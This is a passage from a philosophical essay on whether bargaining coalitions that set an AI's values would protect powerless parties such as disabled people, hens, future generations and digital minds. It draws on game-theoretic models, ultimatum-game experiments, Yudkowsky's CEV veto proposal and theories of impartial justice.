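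A provider who meets an inactive recipient could safely keep everything in that period, but would then be guilty. When they later became recipients, other providers would give them nothing, and when they were providers, active recipients would destroy what they had made. If the game is likely to continue for long enough, a selfish person does better by sharing.

Someone who is inactive for life can never make a mean offer, so they are always innocent and always receive half. Vanderschraaf concludes that people who care only about their own advantage can maintain a system that supports those who never contribute.

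He also considers an unlucky provider who meets only inactive recipients. Under a rule of sharing only with active recipients, this provider would keep everything they make. They still do better under a rule of sharing with everyone if they are inactive more than 29.29% of the time.

This figure is expected if utility is the square root of income, so that a second unit is worth less than the first. Suppose a provider makes 1 unit, and ignore the times when this person is an active recipient. Sharing with everyone gives them half a unit in every period, for a utility of √0.5, or about 0.7071. If people share only with active recipients, this person gets 1 unit when providing and 0 when inactive, so their average utility is the fraction of time they spend providing. That is below 0.7071 if they are inactive more than 0.2929 of the time.

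### Who gains from dropping the permanently dependent

Eriksson thinks the Vulnerability Objection is about whether others have any reason to support people who are inactive all or nearly all of the time, rather than about the unlucky provider. The others do better under a rule that covers everyone than under one that covers only active people. But they could do better still under a rule that covers everyone except the permanently dependent, since the same total would be shared among fewer people.

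Suppose that, of the same 120 people, the 100 in A and B are ordinary workers who are each dependent 40% of the time, and the 20 in C are always dependent. In any period there are 60 providers, 40 temporarily dependent people and 20 permanently dependent people. Each provider makes 1 unit and meets one dependent person at random. Utility is again the square root of income.

| Rule | Ordinary person's average utility | Permanently dependent person's utility |
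|---|---|---|
| Share with nobody | 0.600 | 0 |
| Share half with every dependent person | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Share half only with temporarily dependent people | 0.766 | 0 |

If nobody shares, an ordinary person gets 1 unit 60% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average value of 0.600. If providers share with everyone, each person gets half a unit, worth 0.707, in every period. Under the rule that excludes C, an ordinary person still gets half a unit when dependent, but as a provider they meet one of C's people one time in three and keep the whole unit. They therefore have 1 unit in 20% of periods and half a unit in the other 80%, for an average value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.707 = 0.766.

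Vanderschraaf compares the first two rows, and sharing with everyone wins easily. Eriksson objects that the option in the third row is also available. All 100 ordinary people prefer it, and only C's people lose.

The threat of punishment doesn't ensure that C is included, because it can support the third rule, which excludes C, as well as the second, which shares with everyone. A provider who cheats gains 0.293 once, which is the difference between keeping 1 unit and keeping half. After that nobody helps them, and their average falls to 0.600. Under the second rule, they lose 0.107 per period and need about three periods to lose more than they gained. Under the third, they lose 0.166 per period, and two periods are enough, so the rule that excludes C is easier to enforce. As Eriksson puts it, the right system of punishments can keep almost any behaviour going among selfish people, but Vanderschraaf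 doesn't explain why they would choose to punish those who neglect C.

Vanderschraaf could reply that he claimed only that selfish people can agree to share with everyone, not that they will. Eriksson answers that this doesn't fit a theory based on rational self-interest. People who pick 0.707 when they could have 0.766 must have some other motive, such as altruism.

Ordinary people might still share with everyone if providers often mistook temporarily dependent workers for C's people and gave those workers nothing. The more often this happens, the worse the third rule becomes for ordinary people, and if it always happens they are back at 0.600. But the rule remains better for them than sharing with everyone until providers are wrong about 35% of temporarily dependent workers. Sorting people could also use up resources, but it would be worth doing until it took about 15% of everything the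 providers make. Eriksson thinks identifying people with permanent and severe disabilities is usually rather easy.

### Whether everyone contributes something

Another way to defend the insurance reply is to argue that C's people do contribute. Eriksson considers several versions of this argument, including one based on the fact that a disability depends partly on the surroundings. A person who can't walk is much less disabled in a city with ramps than in one with stairs. Rebuilding the city, or paying for rehabilitation, could turn some dependent people into providers. But selfish providers will pay only if they get back more than they spend, and for some people they won't.

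Someone who can't contribute in one way may contribute in another. Stephen Hawking was severely disabled and did outstanding work in physics. This is a good reason not to treat all disabled people as dependent, but some people can't contribute much in any area.

Other philosophers have looked for contributions that anyone could make. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that severely disabled people raise the level of trust in society by trusting others. Eriksson replies that non-disabled people can do this too, and that disabled people vary as much as other people in how trusting they are. A dependent person might instead offer a provider love and company, but if that person's food depends on making the provider feel loved, the provider can mistreat them and still expect affection.

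The easiest contribution is to obey the law and leave others in peace. Selfish people will reward this only if the person could otherwise harm them, and a person who is dependent enough may be unable to. Some versions avoid this problem by promising only peace, and no resources, in return for peace. The providers give up nothing, but peace isn't enough for someone who can't get food without help.

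If none of this works, a defender can drop the Contribution Requirement and ask people to contribute only if they can. Eriksson finds the resulting theory promising, but doubts that it is still a theory of mutual advantage, because the new condition is there to produce a morally better result. She points out that Vanderschraaf makes a similar criticism of Gauthier's theory, which he says isn't purely one of mutual advantage because it assumes property rights before the bargaining begins.

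Dropping the requirement also leaves it unclear how far to extend the benefits of justice. Vanderschraaf himself says that a society without it might have to extend them to embryos and certain nonhuman creatures, and he concludes that the real danger for the theory is being too inclusive. A hen, like C's people, can be permanently inactive and innocent, so a version of his game could include hens. But by the same arithmetic, the providers would then do better to adopt a rule that left the hens out.

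### How a rule can spread to people it doesn't benefit

Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, is less troubled by the result. His own model, the Mutual Aid Game, is based on a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers took up a collection when one of them was too ill or injured to work. In the model, workers who fail to contribute lose their good standing and get no help if they fall ill, but they can regain that standing by contributing again.

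Sugden represents Vanderschraaf's idea by adding a few people who can never contribute but always have good standing. If there aren't too many of them, contributing is still in each worker's interest as long as the others follow the rule. But he denies that the relationship between these people and the workers is mutually advantageous. Two farmers might agree to help each other with the harvest, but neither would agree to that with someone who could never help.

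Sugden thinks people who can't pay could come under the rule in another way. Once workers are used to the idea that everyone who isn't sick should contribute, it is a small step to add "if they can". The workers might also feel that it would be inhumane to turn away people who can't pay through no fault of their own. Self-interest then helps to preserve the rule, although it wasn't the reason for including these people. He doesn't think it matters much whether the result counts as justice or humanity.

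This is a plausible account of how real customs come to protect people like C, but it is less reassuring about an AI. The rule is stable in the sense that one worker can't gain by breaking it alone, but the 100 ordinary people would all gain by changing it together. Customs often survive because people rarely get a chance to change them together. Negotiating an AI's values would provide that chance, and A and B could use it to replace the old rule with one that leaves C out.

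### Insuring against becoming powerless

A better version of the insurance reply applies to people who still have bargaining power but may lose it. Suppose that none of the 120 people knows who will be permanently dependent, so each has a one-in-six chance of being among the 20. The rule that excludes the permanently dependent is worth only five sixths of 0.766, or 0.638, to each of them. Sharing with everyone is worth 0.707, so they would all choose it. A person would prefer to share with everyone if their chance of permanent dependence was above about 8%.

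People alive today may be in roughly this position if machines could take over most of their work. Many workers can't tell whether they will still be useful in twenty years, and they can use their remaining leverage to demand protection for anyone whose work loses its value. Those whose work kept its value would later be tempted to break the agreement. An AI that reliably valued keeping the agreement could make it more believable than an ordinary political promise.

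But insurers don't usually cover a loss that has already happened. Selfish workers would do best with a policy that covers people who become dependent after it begins and excludes those who are already permanently dependent. Eriksson similarly distinguishes people who become severely disabled later in life, who might benefit from social insurance, from those whose disability is already known. C's people still get nothing, because everybody knows who they are when the policy is written.

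### Possible, guaranteed and probable protection

The disagreement comes partly from different ideas of what a defence of mutual advantage has to show. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the claims that such a theory can't protect vulnerable people, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them.

Vanderschraaf's game is a counterexample to the claim of impossibility. It doesn't guarantee that C is included, because the same players could settle on the rule that excludes C. For some critics, the missing guarantee is what matters, because they hold that justice requires equal basic concern for everybody in all relevant situations. Showing that selfish people sometimes have such concern doesn't meet their objection.

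Anyone judging a coalition argument about AI will mostly want to know how likely inclusion is. Van Schoelandt treats the conditions that make it more or less likely as a subject for further research. The boundary and insurance replies lead to rather different conclusions for the parties at issue here.

| Party | Fear that the line will move | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Young children | Protects them if the line is all living humans | Protects most of them, because they will later be providers |
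| People severely disabled from birth | Protects them if the line is all living humans | Doesn't protect them if others can identify them |
| Isolated tribes | Protects them cheaply, because they are few | Doesn't protect them, because no negotiator expects to join them |
| Stateless refugees | Protects them unless the line is citizenship | May protect them if enough citizens fear losing their own country |
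| Animals | Gives them little or nothing | Gives them nothing, because nobody expects to become one |
| Future generations | Gives them nothing if the line is people now alive | Gives them nothing, because no living person can become one |
| Digital minds | Doubtful even for emulations of human brains | May protect emulations if powerful people expect to become one |

The last row could matter a great deal to Emma. A rich investor who hopes to live on as an emulation has a selfish reason to want laws against deleting or tricking emulations, but might prefer to protect only emulations of people who paid for the procedure. A digital mind that was never human would get nothing from this.

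Even the more favourable entries depend on conditions that AI could change. Weak members have to be useful enough for the strong to care about their fears, and people have to be unsure who will need help. Eriksson suggests that humans may have evolved to share widely because keeping track of who would never contribute wasn't worth the effort. An AI that could predict people's future earnings from their medical and work records might make keeping track very easy.

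## Testing whether the sympathies of the powerful are enough

The replies about boundaries and insurance assume that coalition members care only about themselves. Real people also care about their grandchildren, their dogs and sometimes strangers. Defenders of the coalition argument can therefore say that the powerless don't need a place in the bargain, because bargainers who care about animals or future people will spend part of their share on them.

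This reply adds no moral premise, because it treats concern for hens as just another preference a bargainer might have. The hens themselves still have no bargaining power, so what they get depends on how much the bargainers care about them and how much they would have to give up to help them.

### Buying protection in a parliament

Yudkowsky uses this reply to defend CEV. He borrows Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates have limited influence and can use much of it on the decisions that matter most to them. A minority that cares strongly about something can then outweigh a majority that hardly cares.

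Suppose the 120 people in the earlier example each have one unit of influence over the AI's values. Twelve of them care a lot about hens. The other 108 don't care how hens are treated, but each would get a benefit worth 0.01 units from cruel farming. If the parliament will ban cruel farming once the twelve compensate everyone who loses from the ban, the twelve need 108 × 0.01 = 1.08 units. Each of them gives up 0.09 units, by conceding on matters they care less about, and keeps 0.91.

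Yudkowsky concludes that vegans don't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals. He doubts that most people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so even a small part of the population should be able to prevent it. This is plausible for farming, because hardly anyone would benefit from keeping hens in cages if a machine could make an identical egg without a hen.

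But the more the majority would lose from a ban, the more the twelve have to give up to get it. If cruel farming were worth 0.05 units to each of the 108 people in the majority, the twelve would have to give up 5.4 of their 12 units. If it were worth more than 0.111 units to each, the twelve couldn't get the ban even by giving up all their influence. Some powerless parties also need resources as well as protection from harm. Those resources have to come out of the sympathisers' own share, so the twelve can't meet a need for 20 units when they have only 12.

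The calculation also assumes that cruel farming goes ahead unless somebody negotiates a ban. If it were instead illegal unless the parliament agreed to allow it, the 108 would have to offer the twelve something in return for permission, and the twelve could refuse. The hens' prospects can therefore depend as much on the disagreement point, which is what happens if no deal is reached, as on anyone's feelings.

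Some animal lovers would prefer to build protection into the AI from the start, so they could use their influence on other things. Yudkowsky replies that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to them over anyone else. Making people trade for what they want is a good way to settle a clash of tastes. But if cruelty wrongs the hens, it is odd to ask their defenders to compensate people for giving it up, just as it would be odd to expect opponents of child abuse to pay abusers to stop.

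### How much B would give to C

In the base example, nobody cares about C, and C gets nothing. Now suppose B, which holds 60 units after its deal with A, cares a little about C. If B keeps *b* units and gives *c* units to C, its utility is ln *b* + 0.1 ln *c*. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before, and 0.1 is the weight B puts on C's share compared with its own.

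B will give units to C until one more would add as much to B's utility if B kept it as if C got it. One more unit adds about 1/*b* if B keeps it and 0.1/*c* if C gets it, and these are equal when *c* is a tenth of *b*. Since *b* + *c* = 60, B keeps 54.55 units and gives C 5.45. The gift changes as follows under different assumptions.

| B's holdings | Weight B puts on C | Value of each unit to C | B's gift |
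|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | Normal | 5.45 |
| 60 | 0.05 | Normal | 2.86 |
| 60 | 0.2 | Normal | 10.00 |
| 30 | 0.1 | Normal | 2.73 |
| 60 | 0.1 | Ten times normal | 5.45 |

B gives more if it cares more or has more to give. It doesn't give more if C is needier, because making each unit ten times as valuable to C adds the same amount to B's utility however much B gives. B would also give the same amount if C were a million beings instead of one.

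B could instead care about each member of C separately. If C were 20 people and B put a weight of 0.1 on each, B would give them 40 of its 60 units. C's share would then depend on its size, but only because B happened to care how many people were in C.

The formula is unrealistically favorable to C in one respect. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so B always gives C something if it cares about C at all. Real people who care a little may well give nothing.

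The sympathy reply is more promising if B becomes richer. If a powerful AI made B a thousand times richer, B would give C about 5,455 units without caring any more about C than before. Hens need little, so a very rich society could look after them for a tiny fraction of its income. Digital minds are a harder case because their numbers could grow as fast as the wealth.

If A cared about C as much as B does, but the two blocs gave separately, C would do hardly any better than with B's help alone. Each bloc would give only 2.86 units because the other was already helping, so C would get 5.71, just 0.26 more than from B alone. If A and B agreed to give 5.45 each, C would get 10.91 and both blocs would prefer the result. So if several members of a coalition care about C, they have a reason to make their gifts part of the deal.

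### Games with a powerless player

Economists have studied this kind of sympathy with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Güth and van Damme (1998) added a third player who, like C, could receive a share but had no say in the division.

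Responders could reject offers that treated the third player badly, but experienced responders never did so purely for that player's sake. When responders could see the whole proposal, experienced proposers gave them about a third of the money and the third player less than a tenth. Proposers were more generous to the third player when the responder could see only that player's share, apparently because they worried that a low figure would make them look greedy.

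*Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Riedl and Výrašteková, 2002) describes two similar experiments in which the third player got a consolation payment if the responder rejected the offer. Responders didn't care how large that payment was. In the paper's own game, two responders could each reject the offer, and about half of them took the other's share into account. Some rejected offers that gave the other responder too little, while others rejected offers that gave the other too much, so attention to someone else's share can be a sign of spite as well as sympathy.

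Newspaper readers were kinder in a three-person game that Güth, Schmidt and Sutter ran in the German weekly *Die Zeit*. *Bargaining Outside the Lab* (2007) reports that equal three-way splits were the most common.

Experience may explain part of the difference. Schwaninger (2021) reports in *Sharing with the Powerless Third* that Güth and van Damme's players also mostly agreed on equal three-way splits in the early rounds, and that the third player lost out later, as proposers learned to use their advantage. Governments and companies negotiating over an AI would be experienced bargainers, so they may behave more like the laboratory players in the later rounds than like the newspaper readers.

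Schwaninger's own experiment is the closest to the case of A, B and C. Two people had two minutes to divide 72 points among themselves and a third person, who had no say. They could exchange as many offers as they liked, but if they failed to agree, all three got nothing. Ninety-six bargainers played 20 rounds each, with changing partners.

The third person received 15.8% of the points on average. After the first five rounds, the third person got nothing in 35% of cases and an equal third in 24%. When the third person got something, the two bargainers kept equal amounts 94% of the time. In 720 opening offers, nobody offered to give up more for the third person than they asked their partner to give up. Many people gave the third person a third of the points with one partner and nothing with another.

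Schwaninger explains this with a model in which people dislike having more than someone else, and dislike having less at least as much. Each person has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much they dislike having more. Someone with a weight above two thirds would share equally if they decided alone. When two people bargain, they share equally with the third person if their weights add up to at least four thirds. So someone with a weight of 0.45 will agree to an equal three-way split with a partner at 0.9. With a partner at 0.7, the third person gets nothing, even though that partner would have shared equally if deciding alone.

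This partly supports the parliamentary model, since a bargainer who cares enough can get one who cares much less to go along. But it casts doubt on the assumption that B will give C 5.45 units while A keeps all 60 of its own. If B behaves like Schwaninger's bargainers, it will want A to give up just as much, and if A refuses, C may get nothing.

People sometimes leave others out even when including them would create more to share. In *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*, Okada and Riedl (1999) let a proposer either form a group of three or choose one partner and leave the other person with nothing. Choosing a pair wasted between 6.7% and 30% of the money. The vast majority of proposers still chose a pair, and between a sixth and almost a third of the participants were excluded.

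Okada and Riedl think proposers were selfish and expected responders to reject unfair offers, so including another partner would have left proposers with less for themselves. For example, three people who share 100 units equally get 33 each, but two who share 80 equally get 40 each. The chosen partners didn't punish proposers for leaving somebody out. This is discouraging for C, because people were excluded even though they could have added to the total, which C can't do.

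People with no power can occasionally be treated better than people with a little. In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) used a modified ultimatum game to vary how much power recipients had. As recipients became weaker, the people dividing the money offered them less. But offers rose again when recipients were completely powerless, because the dividers then felt responsible for them. The recipients didn't expect this and wanted more power.

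This is compatible with Güth and van Damme's result, because their proposers also had to satisfy a responder who could reject the offer. People probably feel responsible for a helpless person more easily when nobody else can block the deal. A coalition building an AI has several members who can block a deal, so C shouldn't count on the kindness that Handgraaf and colleagues found.

How people think about the decision may matter too. *We let those with more power keep it* (Young, 2025) reports research with more than 3,000 people in the US suggesting that people tend to find it morally acceptable for a stronger negotiator to get a better deal. Negotiators who see an AI's values as something to bargain over may therefore be less troubled by C's small share than people who see themselves as C's guardians.

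### When the third player is a hen or an unborn person

Participants in these games were always meant to think that the powerless player was another human being. Alexopoulos and colleagues (2012), in *Do we care about the powerless third?*, told students that the third player was someone of their own sex in another laboratory in the same building, though no such person existed. The researchers measured the brain activity of 16 students who believed the story and acted as responders. An early brain response, about 300 milliseconds after each offer, varied with the student's own share but not with the third player's.

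Even so, the students rejected offers that were unfair only to the third player more often than offers fair to everyone, although rejecting an offer cost them money. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that concern for the third player comes from later, more deliberate thought. They add that the players were anonymous, and that people might respond differently to someone they know or can see.

Hens and unborn people are much more distant than a student down the corridor. A participant can easily imagine having been assigned the powerless role, but nobody expects to become a hen. An equal split is also an obvious way to be fair to a third student, but it is far less clear what an equal split would be between a government and every hen alive, or between living people and the trillions who might live later.

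Sympathy also tends to follow group loyalties. In the experiments in *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*, researchers assigned players a group identity, and members of the majority gave a minority player less than they gave one another. This is a bad sign for politically marginal people, and a difference of species might well have a larger effect.

On the other hand, the third player in these games wasn't suffering. Someone who keeps ten euros from a fellow student might pay far more to stop an animal's pain. So we can't infer from the average share of 15.8% in Schwaninger's experiment how much a coalition would spend on hens or on people living in 2200. The resource game that Hauser and colleagues ran, in which most players took less so that later groups would have some, is closer to the case of future people, but those later groups were also participants in the experiment.

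The games are more informative about how bargaining affects generosity. Bargainers who have to satisfy each other first may have little left for anyone else, and people who are willing to share may refuse to give up more than their partners do. Both problems could arise whether the powerless party is a person or an animal.

Bargainers' feelings may also change once they have a powerful AI. Psychologists don't agree on what power does to sympathy. Scholl and colleagues cite one study in which powerful people were less compassionate and another in which power made people more sensitive to others' feelings.

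### When most people gain from the harm

The sympathy reply is weakest when most people want to do the harm. Yudkowsky imagines a case, which he calls the "selfish bastards" problem, where 90% of humanity would want to own artificial people as slaves. The minority who object include Fred, who pays for the CEV project; Grace, who works on it; and Evelyn, who decides not to oppose it.

In the parliament of 120, the 12 people who object have only 12 units of influence to offer the other 108. They can get a ban only if owning artificial people is worth less than 0.111 units on average to each of the others. Yudkowsky supposes that the majority would enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that even a strongly opposed minority couldn't stop them. Greater wealth could make this worse, because people who enjoy cruelty only mildly could then afford many victims.

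If the builders ran CEV anyway, they would be responsible for a horror. But if they read the result and changed it whenever they disliked it, they would be tempted to take over the world themselves. Yudkowsky therefore suggests a three-stage check.

1. The AI works out what everyone on Earth would want. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, giving each of them weight according to their contribution. The contributors' extrapolated wishes can approve or reject everyone's result but can't edit it. If they approve it, the AI carries it out.
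2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's reasoning that would ignore other people's wishes or welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated wishes then approve or reject this fallback.
3. If they reject the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely and the builders think again or follow a plan they agreed on earlier.

Two further rules are meant to keep strategy out of the process. When the AI extrapolates people's wishes, it removes any worry they have about the check, so that nobody's wishes change just to pass it. The contributors must also judge only whether a result is too horrible to allow, and not consider whether they might do better at the next stage.

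Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in the second stage, because anyone who thinks the powerful may ignore others can't consistently complain when the builders ignore them.

The check would probably prevent slavery if most of the contributors felt as Evelyn, Fred and Grace do. But it still relies on sympathy, this time that of the people who built and paid for the AI, because the artificial people have no vote at any stage. If Fred paid for most of the project and would enjoy owning artificial people, his weight could be enough to approve the result.

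Even kind contributors might allow a lot of harm, because they can only approve or reject a whole future. If a future is wonderful for humans and somewhat bad for hens, they may not find it horrible enough to reject, and they can't ask for the same future with better treatment of hens.

The check could also reduce support for the project. Part of CEV's appeal is that everyone gets an equal vote, and people who contributed nothing may not trust a veto that belongs to investors and engineers. Yudkowsky answers that fairness doesn't oblige the builders to run an AI they would regret having built. This is a reasonable defence of a veto, but it would equally defend a contributor who rejected a result because it devoted too many resources to hens.

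Shutting down is risky if a rival project is close behind. Because the contributors have to judge each result on its own, they might reject a bad future and get a worse one from a rival that has no check.

The second stage also depends on who counts as "others". A slave owner might be considerate to every human but see nothing wrong with hurting artificial people. If artificial people count as others, the AI will leave out the part of this person that wants slaves, but only because the builders have already decided that artificial people matter. If they don't count, the AI will keep that part, and the fallback may permit slavery as the first result did.

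## Finding reasons for inclusion that do not depend on power

Yudkowsky's check protects artificial people only if the builders have already decided that artificial people count as "others". Self-interest often gives the builders no reason to include them, and sympathy may fail. A writer who finds the coalition argument too narrow therefore has to add a moral premise. Philosophers have proposed several, and the choice matters because they don't all cover the same parties.

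### Mutual advantage and impartiality

The political philosopher Brian Barry contrasted justice as mutual advantage, the kind of theory that Gauthier defended, with justice as impartiality. Under justice as impartiality, rules are just if one can defend them to everyone they affect, whatever power those people have. A and B would therefore have to justify to C a split that gives them 60 units each and C none.

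Hume claimed that justice applies only between rough equals. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), a section of his book *Theories of Justice*, Barry suggests reading this as an account of when moral rules actually restrain people. Read that way, it explains why victors have killed and enslaved the people they defeated, why European settlers nearly exterminated native peoples in North America and Australia, and why humans treat other animals as they do. But an impartial judge wouldn't accept "they couldn't stop us" as a defence of any of these.

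Barry adds that no theory of mutual advantage can give people a direct duty not to make animals suffer, even though people can train some animals to observe limits.

*Justice and Reciprocity* (Lister, 2010) describes a middle position suggested by Allan Gibbard, in which people can be committed on principle, not just strategically, to treating well those who treat them well. Barry replied that this still leaves out anyone who can't benefit others, such as people born with severe disabilities.

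Lister tries to repair the middle position by separating people who won't contribute from people who can't. He thinks the purpose of fair sharing is to create a relationship in which people recognise one another as equals. Someone who could do their part but refuses shows disrespect, while someone who is unable to do it doesn't. This would include severely disabled people and probably stateless refugees. It is less likely to include hens, which can't recognise anyone as an equal. Lister also holds that some duties, such as the duty not to torture, don't depend on getting anything back, but his examples are about people, so applying these duties to hens would need a further reason.

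### Needs instead of leverage

Allen Buchanan drew a similar distinction in a 1990 article, reprinted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). He calls the ability to benefit or harm others a strategic capacity. Under what he calls justice as reciprocity, only beings with strategic capacities have rights. Under subject-centred justice, rights depend on the individual's own features, such as its needs. Buchanan points out that if all moral rights required the ability to contribute, people would violate nobody's rights by testing bullets on those who can't contribute, or by coating them in bronze to make statues.

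His other main objection is more useful for thinking about AI. Whether someone can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. A person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may struggle where cooperation depends on written contracts, but might do well among hunters and gatherers. More capable people may prefer the complicated arrangement because they gain from it. A theory that gives rights only to contributors provides no way to judge whether this arrangement is fair, because the arrangement determines who contributes.

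AI builders have much more control over who can contribute than earlier societies had. OpenMind designed Emma's situation so that her refusals wouldn't matter, and machines that did all paid work would put many people in C's position. If only contributors had claims, A and B could remove a claim by redesigning the economy or the claimant's mind.

Subject-centred justice bases claims on the individual's own features, so a writer who appeals to it has to say which features matter. If the relevant feature is the capacity to reason about how to live, then refugees, future people and Emma have claims but hens don't. If it is the capacity to suffer, hens have claims too. The unconscious program that runs the grid has no claims based on suffering, but it might have some based on reasoning if reasoning doesn't require experience.

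Martha Nussbaum bases inclusion on sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. She objects that social contract theories confuse who makes the principles of justice with whom the principles are for. Crip HumAnimal's *Books Intersections* (2020), a review of her book *Frontiers of Justice*, explains that she avoids this confusion and can therefore treat all sentient beings as primary subjects of justice. According to Silvers and Stein's *Disability and the Social Contract*, she thinks traditional contract theory excludes three groups, disabled people, poorer nations and animals.

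Her distinction suggests a status that CEV doesn't offer. Under CEV, a hen can matter only as something people care about. If Nussbaum is right, people owe the hen decent treatment even though it has no say in choosing the principles and even if nobody cares about it.

Nussbaum (2006), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, bases how a creature should be treated on what it is able to do and be. Each sentient animal should have a decent chance to live the kind of life characteristic of its species, so it would be wrong to keep a horse permanently still even if it was comfortable. She doesn't think every natural ability deserves protection. A tiger's ability to kill small animals has no value in itself, but a tiger that can't hunt may suffer from frustration. The Bronx Zoo found that a large ball on a rope, with the weight and resistance of a gazelle, seemed to satisfy its tiger.

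Nussbaum wants principles of justice because she considers sympathy too "malleable" and too easily corrupted by people's interest in their own comfort. She would like national constitutions to recognise animals as subjects of justice. As a precedent, she cites an Indian court's ruling in 2000 that circus animals were entitled to a dignified existence.

Her standard is harder to apply to digital minds. Emma's needs are presumably much like a human's, but a mind of an entirely new design belongs to no species. If its characteristic life is whatever its designers gave it, a company could build a mind that flourishes by serving the company. Anyone who objects to this needs a standard that doesn't come from the design.

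### Who one might turn out to be

John Rawls proposed reaching impartial principles by having people choose the principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their talents, wealth and aims. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, explains that this rules out bargaining because people who don't know how strong they are can't hold out for terms that reward strength. Rawls thought they would divide wealth equally unless an unequal division gave the worst-off more.

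Suppose someone has to divide the 120 units without knowing whether they will be A, B or C. The bargain gives the three parties 60, 60 and 0, while an equal division gives them 40 each. Someone who follows Rawls's reasoning compares the worst positions, 0 and 40, and chooses the equal division. If rewarding A and B raised the total to 150, Rawls's rule would allow a division of 54, 54 and 42, because C would have more than 40.

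The economist John Harsanyi thought people behind the veil would instead choose the division with the highest average utility. If every unit of income adds the same utility, both divisions average 40 and the chooser is indifferent. If utility is the square root of income, the average is 5.16 under the bargain and 6.32 under equality, so the chooser would pick equality, and C is also protected under Harsanyi's view.

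But suppose the chooser knows they will be either A or B. They will get 60 units if they leave C out and 40 if they include C, so they leave C out on both Rawls's reasoning and Harsanyi's. The veil protects C only if the chooser might turn out to be C, and somebody has to list the possible positions before the choice begins.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*, Rawls assumed a society whose members all cooperate fully throughout their adult lives. The people who choose its principles of justice therefore know that neither they nor anyone they represent is severely and permanently disabled, so they have no selfish reason to design a society that includes severely disabled people. Rawls left the treatment of severely disabled people to later legislation.

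Stark defends this assumption as a way of separating what contributors owe each other from what they owe to dependent people, and denies that it must make dependent people's claims less important. She also suggests dropping it at the next stage, when the choosers design a constitution. Henry Richardson examines versions that drop it from the start. Nussbaum concedes that his versions would largely avoid the exclusion, but doubts that they are still contract theories. Either way, severely disabled people are safer under Richardson's versions only because he added them to the list.

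Barry sees no obstacle in principle to adding animals. He imagines representatives of every sentient species negotiating aboard Noah's Ark without knowing which species they belong to. David Richards, who developed a theory similar to Rawls's, included people with severe mental disabilities but not animals, partly because he thought chance determines which human someone is, but not whether they are human. Barry replies that if someone can imagine having been a slave girl in ancient Egypt, they can equally imagine having been one of Elizabeth II's corgis.

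He doubts, however, that imagining this helps much. If bears suffer when people set dogs on them for sport, that is already a reason to condemn the sport, and asking what one would want as a bear only adds puzzles about identity. He recommends starting from a conclusion and looking for the weakest premise that supports it. Giving animals' interests almost any weight is enough to condemn a great deal of cruelty, so the argument doesn't need Peter Singer's very demanding principle of equal consideration for all interests. Looking for the weakest premise is good advice for anyone addressing a coalition, because its members might agree to give suffering some weight but refuse to weigh hens' interests equally with humans'.

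Rawls put animals outside the theory of justice but still thought it wrong to be cruel to them, while he made duties to future people depend on whether living people cared about their descendants. Barry also noticed the odd result that if the living were indifferent to their remote descendants, their only reason not to poison the planet would be that future animals would suffer.

### Choosing principles for an AI behind a veil

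Researchers have tested what people choose when they don't know their position. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an early experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which 34 groups of five students considered principles for distributing income. In practice rounds, each student chose a principle, drew an income class at random and received a dollar for every $10,000 of income. Many participants in this line of research preferred a guaranteed minimum combined with a high total.

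Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied the idea to AI. They recruited 2,508 people in five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer programs, which most participants believed were human, for a bonus that grew with the harvest. Some players' fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the players with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

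| Study | What was different | People recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants harvested in a live game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Labels "A" and "B" replaced the descriptions of the principles | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. For example, if half of the informed participants chose to help the worst-off, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The estimate of 9.3 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6.

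The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked what they would choose for another round. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen from behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to that choice when it no longer suited them, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. This is encouraging, but the extra round was hypothetical, so no one lost money by keeping to their choice.

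Fairness seems to explain participants' choices behind the veil better than fear of drawing a poor field does. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' own explanations accounted for 51.2% of the variation in those choices, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. Even participants who knew they were playing with bots were more likely to help the worst-off if they chose behind the veil. They may have been applying a habit of fairness to players that had no interests. If so, the veil can make people fairer without making them better at noticing who can suffer.

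The other players couldn't reject the participant's choice, and the participant expected to remain anonymous, so the results suggest that people can be fair to those with no power over them. But everyone in the experiment could have drawn the worst field, while nobody choosing an AI's values could turn out to be a hen. Blocs A and B also know who they are, so they would have to agree to choose as if they didn't. If they expect to lose 20 units each by doing so, only a prior commitment to impartiality would lead them to agree.

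### Trustees for beings that can't argue

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. There is no veil of ignorance, so people know their own positions when they compare the objections they could raise.

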